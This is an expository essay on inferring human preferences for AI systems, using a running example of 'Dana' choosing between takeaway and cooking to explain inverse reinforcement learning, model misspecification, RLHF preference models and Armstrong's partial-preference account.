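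Even if a future Centaur could predict everything Dana would do in any situation, the engineer would only have Dana's policy, which the impossibility theorem already assumes is known. Training for accuracy adds no further information, because the network scores equally well whether it represents Dana as liking takeaway or as giving in to temptation when she orders it.

A good predictor would still save the engineer a lot of work. She could test it with a full fridge, a binding choice in the morning or a lock on the delivery app to distinguish a steady Dana from a tempted or mistaken one, without bothering the real Dana for weeks. She could also use it to find gaps in a simpler model. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products on the basis of expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a short, readable model did not, then used them to improve the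 readable model. The engineer would then know that Dana chooses differently in the morning and in the evening, but she would still have to decide which choice is the mistake.

### What a wrong model costs

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a model can fit behaviour well and still be badly wrong about the preferences behind it. In one of their examples, a student studies every night for a distant exam. The studying is unpleasant, so an observer has to explain it by the value of something that happens much later. They add that companies mostly have short records of many people's behaviour, which rarely show a plan from beginning to end.

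Such an inference is fragile. Suppose the student discounts by 0.99 a day and the exam is 100 days away. Today the exam is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its full value to the student. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 puts this at 13 per cent, and so overestimates the exam's full value by a factor of 2.8 when explaining the same evening of study. Seeing more evenings like this would make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate.

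A wrong model can even be worse than no inference at all. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with systematic biases, and an observer who treated these people as merely noisy sometimes ended up with a worse estimate of the reward than it started with. For example, cooking is worth 3.65 more to the tempted Dana than takeaway when nothing is discounted, and she orders takeaway on 70 per cent of evenings, so she loses about 2.6 points an evening by her own mistakes. An assistant that takes her for a steady Dana will order takeaway every evening, and she will lose 3.65 points an evening.

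A more encouraging result from the same work is that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a rational one when the observer has the right model. In one example, a person stands near a hole, and there are two rewards whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. If the observer knows that she is an optimist, a single step shows which reward she values more.

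Dana could be informative in the same way. When friends come to dinner, a prudent Dana makes pasta because she can't spoil it. An overconfident Dana attempts the dish she would most like to eat, and the engineer learns what it is. But if the engineer doesn't know that Dana is overconfident, she may conclude that Dana enjoys risk.

### When small errors stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case it does not. They construct biases that change behaviour only slightly but make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large.

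Dana's choices show how this can happen. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the inferred advantage of ordering is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often she orders. If a habit unrelated to her preferences raises p from 0.70 to 0.72, the inferred advantage rises from 0.85 to 0.94, which is harmless. If the habit instead raises p from 0.99 to 0.999, her behaviour changes on less than one evening in a hundred, but the inferred advantage rises from 4.6 to 6.9. As p gets closer to 1, even smaller changes in behaviour produce even larger changes in the inferred advantage.

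Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, under a condition that excludes such cases. The condition is that the log-probability the model gives to each choice is strongly concave in the reward, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Let θ be the true reward and θ̂ the inferred one. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, here between how the person acts and how the model says someone with reward θ would act. Then

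(θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) · D.

In Dana's case this is easy to derive. The divergence is zero at the inferred reward, because there the model matches her behaviour exactly. Away from that reward, the divergence grows at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. So if the divergence at the true reward is small, the true reward must be nearby. For a choice between two dinners, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is about 0.20 when she orders on 72 per cent of evenings and 0.001 when she orders on 99.9 per cent. The bound is therefore useful when a person's choices vary, but becomes nearly useless as they approach always making the same choice.

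The condition limits the error in the reward for a given error in the model, but it doesn't make the model's error small. For the tempted Dana, a model without temptation predicts she will order on about 1 evening in 40, but she orders on 28 in 40, so D is large and the bound allows a large error in the reward.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate worked out which departures from a standard model leave its conclusions sound, meaning that the inferred reward has the same best policy as the true one. By this test, the Boltzmann model is very robust. It takes the most frequent action to be the best one, so it gives the right best policy whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, however she behaves otherwise. Neither a wrong value of β nor systematic mistakes therefore make the conclusion unsound, as long as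 she doesn't make any one mistake as often as she takes the best action in any state.

Dana meets this condition if she is steady but not if she is tempted. Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of what actions lead to. As in the economists' problem, Dana's choices would be the same whether a sluggish morning lowers her reward by 1 and her discount factor is 0.9, or lowers it by 2 and her discount factor is 0.45. Suppose the first is true and ordering gives her 1.2 more than cooking tonight, so ordering is better by 0.3 overall. If the observer and the assistant both use 0.45, the errors in the discount factor and the inferred reward cancel, and the assistant orders. If someone later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred reward, ordering comes out worse by 0.6.

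A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues arises because the two papers measure error differently. If Dana ordered on 50.5 per cent of evenings and a small quirk reduced this to 49.5, the inferred advantage of ordering would change from 0.02 to −0.02. The error in the reward would be tiny, but the ranking would be reversed. An assistant that only had to choose dinner would lose little from this, though one that used the ranking to plan Dana's whole year might lose more.

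Villin and colleagues have since proved a bound for experts who are slightly mistaken about their task, or whose choices are more or less random than the observer assumes. Their measure is the shortfall, which is how much of the true reward a policy loses compared with the best one. In outline,

shortfall of the learned reward ≲ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (the expert's own shortfall),

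where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Collecting more demonstrations does nothing to the second term. If the only mistake is in the assumed level of randomness, this term is limited by the square of the relative error, so being 20 per cent out can cost four times as much as being 10 per cent out.

The bound requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain what the expert does in every environment. A driver who slightly overrates the importance of a smooth ride would meet this condition. The tempted Dana would not, because no single reward for dinners can explain, without a change in discounting, why she orders takeaway on 70 per cent of evenings but chooses it on only 44 per cent of mornings. Even if she did meet the condition, the second term would be as large as her own losses. The bound guarantees only that the assistant will not be much worse than the person it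 learned from, and Dana wanted one that was better than she was.

### Choosing what people's answers measure

Much of this applies equally to the comparisons that chatbot developers and roboticists collect. When a person watches two short clips and picks one, the developer has to assume what she is comparing. The usual assumption is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for using regret instead:

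regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ],

where V* is the most the agent could still earn from a state and Q* is the most it could earn after taking the action it took. A clip that contains only the best actions has a regret of zero.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is the only thing penalized within the clips. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

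Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, a learner with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips can recover a reward whose best policies match those of the true reward. They also show that a learner that assumes people choose by partial return can fail to do this, even when the assumption is correct. In one example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking at 11 and not at 9, so the learner can't tell from her answers whether the agent should gamble. If she sometimes made mistakes, their frequency would help the learner estimate the prize.

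Learned rewards can also fail in tasks that can end early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points higher at every step, all clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences between them don't change. But an agent trained on this reward gains 1 point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

To compare the two models on real people, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game in which a van gains or loses money on a grid of roads, coins, roadblocks and sheep. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, on a scale where guessing scores 0.69. The partial return model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54 per cent and the regret model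 about 57 per cent, so regret describes people better, but both models are only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50 per cent.

When the researchers split the data into sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the other model. With larger sets, both models' rewards always did. The regret model assumes that people can tell what the best move is, but the game was hard enough that volunteers often couldn't. This assumption would be harder to satisfy in a household. To compare two of her evenings by regret, Dana would have to know the best evening she could have had.

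### Training people to fit the model

A developer can try to get people to express preferences in the way a model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026).

The first was to show each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, the answers moved towards whichever model the number came from, and the rewards learned from them were generally better. This shows that people's answers are easy to influence, but the method isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward.

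The second was to teach people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge clips by it. Ten people in each group then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training brought the answers closer to the intended model. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards. Training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so answers can conform more closely to a model and still be less useful for learning the reward.

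The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and collected their answers in a different game about a spaceship. This setup is closer to real use, where nobody knows the reward in the target task. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial return model.

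The third way was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that pointed towards a particular model. This takes almost no effort, but it had clear effects only for some models in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This was easy to ensure in their experiments because the volunteers were playing for a score that the researchers had set. It is harder with Dana. Her answers will favour takeaway if the engineer teaches her to judge an evening by the pleasure it contains, and cooking if she learns to judge it by where it leads. Either lesson could also change what she wants for dinner. Either way, the engineer has put her own normative assumption into the training, where Dana can at least see it and dispute it.

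People also adapt their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people answered differently when they believed a machine would learn from their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. For the same reason, Dana might tell her assistant that she prefers salads. A model that treats her answer as a report of what she enjoys would be wrong, but the answer is good evidence of what she wants the assistant to encourage.

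### A test with instructed priorities

All of these methods are difficult to check on people, because nobody has a list of a person's true preferences to compare the results with. Language models offer a partial substitute, since a researcher can tell them what to care about. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave three language models 23 sets of priorities. Each set combined concern for the model's own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality between the two, and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims could conflict: contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss, and harvesting a shared resource.

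The researchers used the player's choices to estimate the weight on each aim and five features of decision-making: how closely choices follow their estimated value, how strongly later consequences count, how often the player looks only one step ahead, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random. This required substantial assumptions. They didn't allow the player to prefer worse options systematically, which excludes the mirror image. They made the sizes of the weights add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would look the same as more consistent choices. They also treated good planning as more likely than bad planning from the start, much as Shah and colleagues assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator.

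With these assumptions, the estimated weights followed the instructed ones fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates were most accurate for extreme instructions. Models told to care only about reducing inequality had an average estimated weight of 0.98 out of 1 on it. Finer differences mostly disappeared, as instructed weights of one third and one half on material payoffs led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

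Estimates could also depend heavily on the game. Models told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about a shared loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource, possibly because harvesting less can both protect the resource and raise the player's own earnings, so the same choices fit either motive. Dana's engineer would have the same problem if the healthy dinner were also the cheap one.

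The instructed weights are an imperfect ground truth, because a language model may not follow its instructions. When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their instructed values and fitted only the features of decision-making, they predicted new choices less well than when they fitted both. This suggests that the language models' priorities differed somewhat from their instructions, or that the assumed list of aims left something out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

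The researchers also gave the models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences, in which each question stands alone. When not told what to prioritize, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in these tests, but in the games they gave their partner's payoffs almost no weight. The difference remained in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning can't fully explain it. However, what the researchers learned from one game helped predict choices in the others. These results give mixed support to the idea of learning a person's planner where the reward is known and using it elsewhere. Whether this works seems to depend on how similar the two settings are.

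Abels and colleagues accept that estimating preferences and decision-making together does not uniquely separate the two. They also used only one wording for each set of priorities, and their partners followed rules disclosed in advance. If the partners had been unpredictable, a player's wrong guesses about them could have been mistaken for preferences, as happens with Dana's wrong guess about the grocer.

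## Locating preferences in a person's internal models

The impossibility theorem applies to everything Dana does or would do, but not to the processes in her brain that produce this behavior. Stuart Armstrong proposes looking for her preferences in those processes.

### Alice's call

Armstrong and Mindermann introduce the idea with a hand of poker. Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house that Bob can beat only with the other two tens. She can call, matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and let him take the pot.

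Bob could be holding any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one is the pair of tens. Based on the cards alone, Alice is almost certain to win. But Bob has been betting very confidently, which suggests he has a strong hand.

Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is judging Bob's cards by the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, because whatever she wins he loses. Either way, she acts rationally given her estimate of his cards.

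Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that Alice is running one of two short programs, and that someone can read it.

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alice's cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimated chance that Alice wins, P | 989/990 | 0.2 (an invented figure) |
| Rule | call if P is above 0.5, otherwise fold | call if P is below 0.5, otherwise fold |

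Both programs call, but a reader of the code can see which Alice is trying to win.

If Alice were human, it would be easier to watch her play another hand. If Bob accidentally showed her a losing pair, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this in a footnote, but add that anyone who interprets people this way is already making many normative assumptions. For example, an Alice who wants Bob to win but whose planner reverses the sign of every reward would also call, and it takes an assumption to rule her out.

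Reading the code has a weakness too, since it depends on variable names, which neurons don't have. If someone renames P "the chance that Bob wins", the program for money runs exactly as before but seems to describe a woman who calls whenever she expects to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their reading works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

### Three levels of access

Armstrong has since described three levels of access an observer can have to an agent. With black-box access, the observer can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, but can't see its internal workings. With white-box access, she can follow every step of the agent's algorithm, but isn't told what the steps are for. With structured white-box access, she also has labels showing which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

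In the poker example, an observer with black-box access can see when Alice calls. With white-box access, the observer can also see that she computes a number from her cards and compares it with 0.5. Only structured white-box access shows that this number is her estimate of her chance of winning.

Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the difficulty lies in inferring the next level from it. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and some contain steps that do nothing. An engineer who has only the behaviour can deal with this fairly well by preferring simple algorithms, or whichever one serves her purpose.

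Simplicity doesn't help the engineer work out which parts of a brain to label beliefs and which to label preferences. Suppose a diagram of Dana's brain shows two boxes that both receive information from her senses and both feed a third box that selects her actions. The engineer could call the first box beliefs and the second preferences, or the other way round, without changing the diagram. She could also shrink both boxes to wires that pass signals along and count the rest of the brain as the action selector. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because she doesn't need to specify where one box ends and the next begins.

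Armstrong's remedy is to say more about what the labels mean. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so seeing the grocer's lit window once should change the belief box immediately and the preference box hardly at all. For humans, the engineer can add that a sudden change in preferences often comes with a personal crisis, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. As she adds such assumptions, fewer parts of the brain fit each label. But she has to supply the assumptions herself, because the unlabelled diagram doesn't contain them. People can interpret each other without a diagram because they have a theory of mind, an everyday understanding of other people's mental states that lets an audience recognise fear when a speaker freezes on stage.

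### Partial preferences

Armstrong looks for what he calls partial preferences and does not expect to find a finished reward function in anyone's head. A partial preference consists of an internal model, two situations the person compares within it that differ in one respect, and a weight for how much the difference matters to her. In his examples, someone wishes she were rich rather than poor, avoids an alley for fear of a mugging, or finds something much worse because there are witnesses.

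The tempted Dana has at least two partial preferences about dinner. In one internal model she pictures eating, and she prefers having the takeaway's rich taste to not having it, with a weight of 4. In another she pictures the night, and she prefers sleeping to lying awake with heartburn, with a weight of 6. When she opens the delivery app, the first picture is vivid and the second is faint. A mistaken Dana would instead picture a walk to a dark shop, and the steady Dana might picture only the meal. All three have the same receipts, but an observer who could see these pictures could easily tell them apart.

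Armstrong's first formal definition is in *Partial preferences and models* (2019). It splits a description of the world into foreground variables y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables z, which she isn't. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and states that

y⁺ + z is better than y⁻ + z, for every z,

where "+" means combining foreground and background into a complete world. When someone wonders whether to walk or run home, the foreground might include how tired she is and how she would look running. The background includes the GDP of Sweden, the number of deaths from malaria and the distance to the Voyager 2 space probe.

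These background variables are irrelevant only within a normal range, since she would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on her head. So "for every z" means "for every z that she takes for granted", and people never write down what they take for granted. According to the essay, this rarely matters for the decision at hand, since someone can be wrong about malaria by a factor of a thousand and still decide whether to run.

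The definition soon proved too narrow because it compares only two foreground values. It can't express the thought that the more people smile, the better, which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. *Toy model piece #1* (2019) therefore allowed any preorder, a ranking in which if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This was too broad because it also allowed circular preferences, such as a belief that Australia's cities get nicer as one goes clockwise round the coast, and other structures that hardly resemble anything in a person's mind.

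A third version, in *Toy model piece #4* (2019), uses a rule ℓ that turns one possible world into another. The person prefers each world w that the rule covers to the altered world:

w is better than ℓ(w).

For smiles, ℓ removes one smile and leaves the rest alone. Applying it repeatedly gives a chain from many smiles down to none. For Dana's nights, ℓ could add heartburn, which gives a chain of two worlds, or remove an hour of sleep, which gives a longer one. ℓ has only one result for each starting world and must never turn two different worlds into the same one. A reader asked how ℓ could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, and Armstrong answered that he would count this as two partial preferences.

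Armstrong treats the weights in a similar way. Every step within a partial preference counts equally, so if someone cares a lot about one step and hardly at all about another, the two steps belong to separate partial preferences with separate weights. These definitions are provisional. In *Toy model piece #1*, he expects that a better one will require looking at how people actually model things in their heads.

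Many of the opinions people express combine several partial preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of being asked whether to save a relic in Notre-Dame at the cost of human lives. Someone who answers at once that no object is worth a life has made a single comparison in a single model. If she instead thinks about worshippers, then history, then the victims' families before deciding, her verdict draws on several partial preferences but isn't one itself, because she never held it within a single model. Similarly, when Dana says "I'd rather order tonight", she may be adding up taste, tiredness and washing-up. An engineer who recorded her answer as one preference would lose these parts, which are needed to infer what Dana wants once the café opens or the dishwasher arrives.

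### Why the theorem no longer applies, and what replaces it

The theorem shows that a policy fits every reward, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's definition, which doesn't take the reward from the policy. A machine could choose every action by looking it up in an enormous table of what Dana would do in each situation. It would have Dana's policy, but it would never picture a night of heartburn or compare it with anything, so it would have no partial preferences. The definition therefore conflicts with any philosophy of mind on which two systems with the same inputs and outputs must have the same mental states, and Armstrong accepts this.

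The definition also rules out the reversed account, in which Dana wants heartburn and her planner flips the sign of her reward. That account predicts her behaviour perfectly, but in her internal model the night with heartburn is worse, and Armstrong counts that judgement as her preference.

But Armstrong calls his definition a normative assumption and says that nothing in the universe forces anyone to adopt it. Someone with a complete scan of Dana's brain could agree with him about every neuron and still maintain that her real preferences are whatever she would choose after a year of reflection, or whatever makes her feel best. The definition is useful because it is a single, explicit assumption, close to what people ordinarily mean by a preference. It also covers every topic, so the engineer doesn't need a new assumption about rationality each time she moves from food to money or friendship.

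### Finding out what a symbol means

The engineer still needs labels for what she finds in Dana's brain. If she finds a pattern of activity, she has to work out whether it stands for heartburn, the grocer or nothing in particular. Philosophers call the question of what makes a symbol inside a system about something outside it the symbol grounding problem. A dictionary alone can't solve it, since it explains each word with other words. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* introduces the problem with a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script nobody can read, and argues that an algorithm has to solve it in practice, at least to some extent.

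Armstrong tests symbols one at a time. *Bridging syntax and semantics empirically* argues that writers should ask whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept, whereas most ask how symbols could have meaning in theory. The philosopher John Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. For Armstrong, the thermostat's problem is that its internal state matches the temperature poorly outside its usual surroundings, whereas a person who thinks "it's cold in here" can allow for a candle heating the thermometer.

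The test measures how much the internal variable reveals about the external one. If G is a pattern in Dana's brain and X is whether the grocer is open, then the information that G carries about X is

I(G; X) = H(X) − H(X | G),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | G) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows G. Suppose Dana walks past the shop at all hours, finds it open half the time, and G matches what she finds on 95 per cent of her walks. The uncertainty about X is 1 bit, and G removes 0.71 of it. That is good evidence that G stands for an open grocer.

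The mistaken Dana shows why the choice of situations matters. When she is at home in the evening, her G stays close to "shut" whatever the grocer is doing, so it carries almost no information about the shop. An engineer who tested G only on those evenings would conclude that it has nothing to do with the shop, and would miss her false belief. A false belief is recognisable only if the symbol is accurate elsewhere, so Armstrong's approach needs evidence from a wide range of ordinary situations. Someone also has to decide which situations show the symbol working properly and which show it going wrong, though this is easy in the grocer example.

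A single correlation rarely settles what a symbol stands for, because so many things are correlated with one another. In Armstrong's account, each concept has a web of connotations, meaning other concepts that vary with it in normal life. For an open grocer, the web includes a lit window, people with bags and the smell of bread. He argues that partial preferences mostly concern normal life, where it makes little difference which of several closely correlated things a symbol stands for.

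Armstrong gives the same answer to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing can't distinguish them because the two always occur together. Armstrong sees no real problem for his purposes, since someone who wants the rabbit kept safe also wants its parts kept safe. This answer is convincing for rabbits, but it fails when an unfamiliar situation separates things that used to go together, which is part of the pointers problem. The web can still help in such cases. "Natural" means little in a world where everything is manufactured, but people who ask for natural food often want it to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those words still apply.

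The test is also easy to cheat, even by accident. Suppose the engineer records whether the grocer is open on ten evenings and searches 10,000 neurons for one that was active on exactly the evenings it was open. If every neuron fired at random, each would have one chance in 1,024 of matching, so she should expect about ten meaningless perfect matches. If she may also combine neurons with a formula she chooses, she can match almost anything. Armstrong calls this symbol grounding overfitting and guards against it by excluding internal variables that are overly complicated or too specific. Testing the matches on new data, the usual precaution in statistics, also helps. If the engineer tests her ten random neurons on ten new evenings, the chance that any of them matches again is about 1 per cent.

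### Fears the person does not endorse

Suppose Dana once burned her hand on hot oil and now flinches whenever she imagines a frying pan. In her internal model, she compares an evening with the pan to the same evening without it, and strongly prefers the second. Her flinch is a partial preference, though she thinks it silly and wishes it would go away.

Philosophers use the word "alief" for an automatic attitude like this, which can persist in someone who believes the opposite. Armstrong suggests treating aliefs as subconscious partial preferences. Some cause no difficulty, such as the fear of touching a fire, which hardly anyone wants to lose. A fear of flying is harder to handle, since many people who have it would rather not. Fear on amusement park rides is harder still. The rides are extremely safe, and nobody wants to be paralysed with terror on one. But a ride that felt perfectly safe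 would be dull, so the ideal amount of fear is somewhere in between.

To decide how much the flinch should count, the engineer needs to know what Dana thinks of it, and studying the flinch more closely won't tell her that. Dana's opinion of the flinch is a meta-preference, and Armstrong lets meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences when he combines them all into one reward.

Armstrong's definition treats temptation the same way. Earlier methods had to classify Dana's evening craving as either part of her reward or a fault in her planner. His definition counts it as a preference from the outset, even if she regrets it in the morning, and her other preferences may then outweigh it. This is cautious, since it doesn't discard anything she might turn out to care about. But it postpones the question of what counts as a mistake, and it makes the result depend heavily on how her preferences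 are weighted.

### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Other researchers agree that preferences have an inner structure but look for it elsewhere. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts with the problems of defining preferences purely by behaviour. In a test called Less Is More, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often keep pointing at the five, even though they understand the rule. A record of their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats, though presumably none of them would agree.

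Sotala's alternative builds on value in the technical sense, the total reward a situation is likely to lead to. A learner needs to group situations likely to lead to similar rewards, and Sotala proposes that concepts exist partly to do this. On this account, a human value is a concept that covers situations in which the person has been rewarded before and that now carries its own feeling. This feeling, which psychologists call affect, is the brain's record of how good or bad such situations tend to be.

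If affect plays this role, it should change with the person's needs and spread between related situations, and Sotala cites evidence for both. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but when they are short of salt they seek it out, even before they have tasted it in that state. Someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest visiting one. A reinforcement learner similarly spreads value from an outcome back to the situations that precede it. Other studies found that people's feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours, and that feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it. These results show that affect influences choices, but not that affect is what people value.

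In Sotala's account, Dana's concept of takeaway has a good feeling attached to it when she is hungry and a bad one at three in the morning. An assistant could map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, then predict how she would feel about a dinner she has never had. But it would also have to decide in which moods her feelings reflect what she wants.

It would also have to choose whether to count wanting or liking. Neuroscientists have found that the two depend on separate brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. Dana might crave takeaway and hardly enjoy it. Sotala concentrates on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong makes, and an engineer who counted wanting instead could infer a different reward from the same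 brain.

Affect has a practical advantage over partial preferences because an engineer can detect a feeling without reconstructing a whole internal model. But the engineer can't tell from a feeling about takeaway whether Dana is responding to its taste, its convenience or the company she used to share it with. Sotala acknowledges other gaps in his account. It can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why the addict carries on. When he published it, the account also wasn't specific enough to make new, testable predictions.

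### Values that follow from other values

Most of what a person cares about will never show in their behaviour. For example, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health, and not from watching how the cousin deals with scorpions.

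De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are more orderly than AI researchers tend to assume. People value many things because they expect those things to lead to others they value. For example, Miriam values a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An ordinary utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Given data on her getting the vaccine, an inverse reinforcement learner might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for predicting that she washes her hands in winter.

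He writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value, r(o), plus its effect on other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The impact of o on x is the difference that o makes to the expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

Here ¬ means "not", and P is the probability the person herself assigns. For the tempted Dana, let o be a takeaway with an intrinsic value of 4, and let x be heartburn. Having heartburn is worth −6 to her, and not having it is worth 0. If she believes that takeaway always gives her heartburn and that she never has it otherwise, the impact is −6. The takeaway is then worth 4 − 6 = −2, which matches its earlier undiscounted value.

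The formula also covers things Dana has never come across. Suppose a chemist starts selling a tablet that prevents heartburn two times in three. On an evening when she has takeaway, the tablet lowers her chance of heartburn from 1 to 1/3, so its impact is −6 × 1/3 − (−6 × 1) = 4. The engineer can predict that she would value the tablet at 4 points, a number that a list of her past choices could not have provided.

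But the method needs some values and beliefs to start from. The engineer would again face the trade-off between belief and desire if she knew only that Dana valued the tablet at 4 points. De Font-Reaulx treats this trade-off as a separate problem and relies on prior knowledge about the person to reduce it.

The formula uses Dana's beliefs even when they are false. If she blames her heartburn on stress, she expects a takeaway to make no difference to it, so V(takeaway) rises from −2 to 4. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if he does so only because he thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves the question open. Armstrong takes a definite position on a similar case, in which someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. He holds that the preferences that count are for happiness and respect, and that a machine should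 steer the man away if he is deluded about the relationship. De Font-Reaulx's structure makes this easy, because the engineer can keep Dana's intrinsic values and replace her probabilities with better ones.

How much the method can predict depends on how many of a person's values follow from others. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the instrumental structure, citing studies in which the brain seems to compute expected values in a common currency. Those studies are good evidence that people can weigh one thing against another, but weaker evidence that a few basic values generate the rest. On Sotala's account, a concept can keep feeling good long after the reward behind it has gone, so that people come to value it for its own sake. Dana may love Friday takeaways because of friends who have since moved away. In the formula, a value like this goes into r(o), and the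 engineer has to discover it separately. If Dana has thousands of them, the formula is still correct but predicts much less. The formula should work best for scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten nearly everything a person cares about, and worst for tastes and traditions.

### What if nothing in the brain is a preference?

All three accounts assume that the brain contains something that fits their description, but it may not. Some philosophers have argued that if the brain stores information as neural networks do, with everything spread over the same connections, no one can say which belief or desire took part in a particular inference. One of Armstrong's readers raised the milder possibility that preferences are a function of the brain's variables that only outside observers compute. Dana's brain would then contain all the information needed to compute her preferences but never compute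 them.

Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and that people interpret each other this way too. In reply to the reader, he suggested that the onlookers' function is a labelled model at another level, located in their heads. He also thinks preferences might be a natural way of dividing up an agent once someone has put enough effort into defining them. A partial preference does not need its own region of the brain. If Dana imagines the heartburn and recoils, something in her head distinguishes the two nights, though it may involve millions of neurons.

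This reply is persuasive as long as the function is simple. If a simple function of Dana's brain activity predicts her reactions to nights she has never imagined before, the engineer has learned something about Dana. But a function with enough adjustable parts could be used to attribute preferences even to the weather, so guarding against overfitting matters as much here as it does for symbols.

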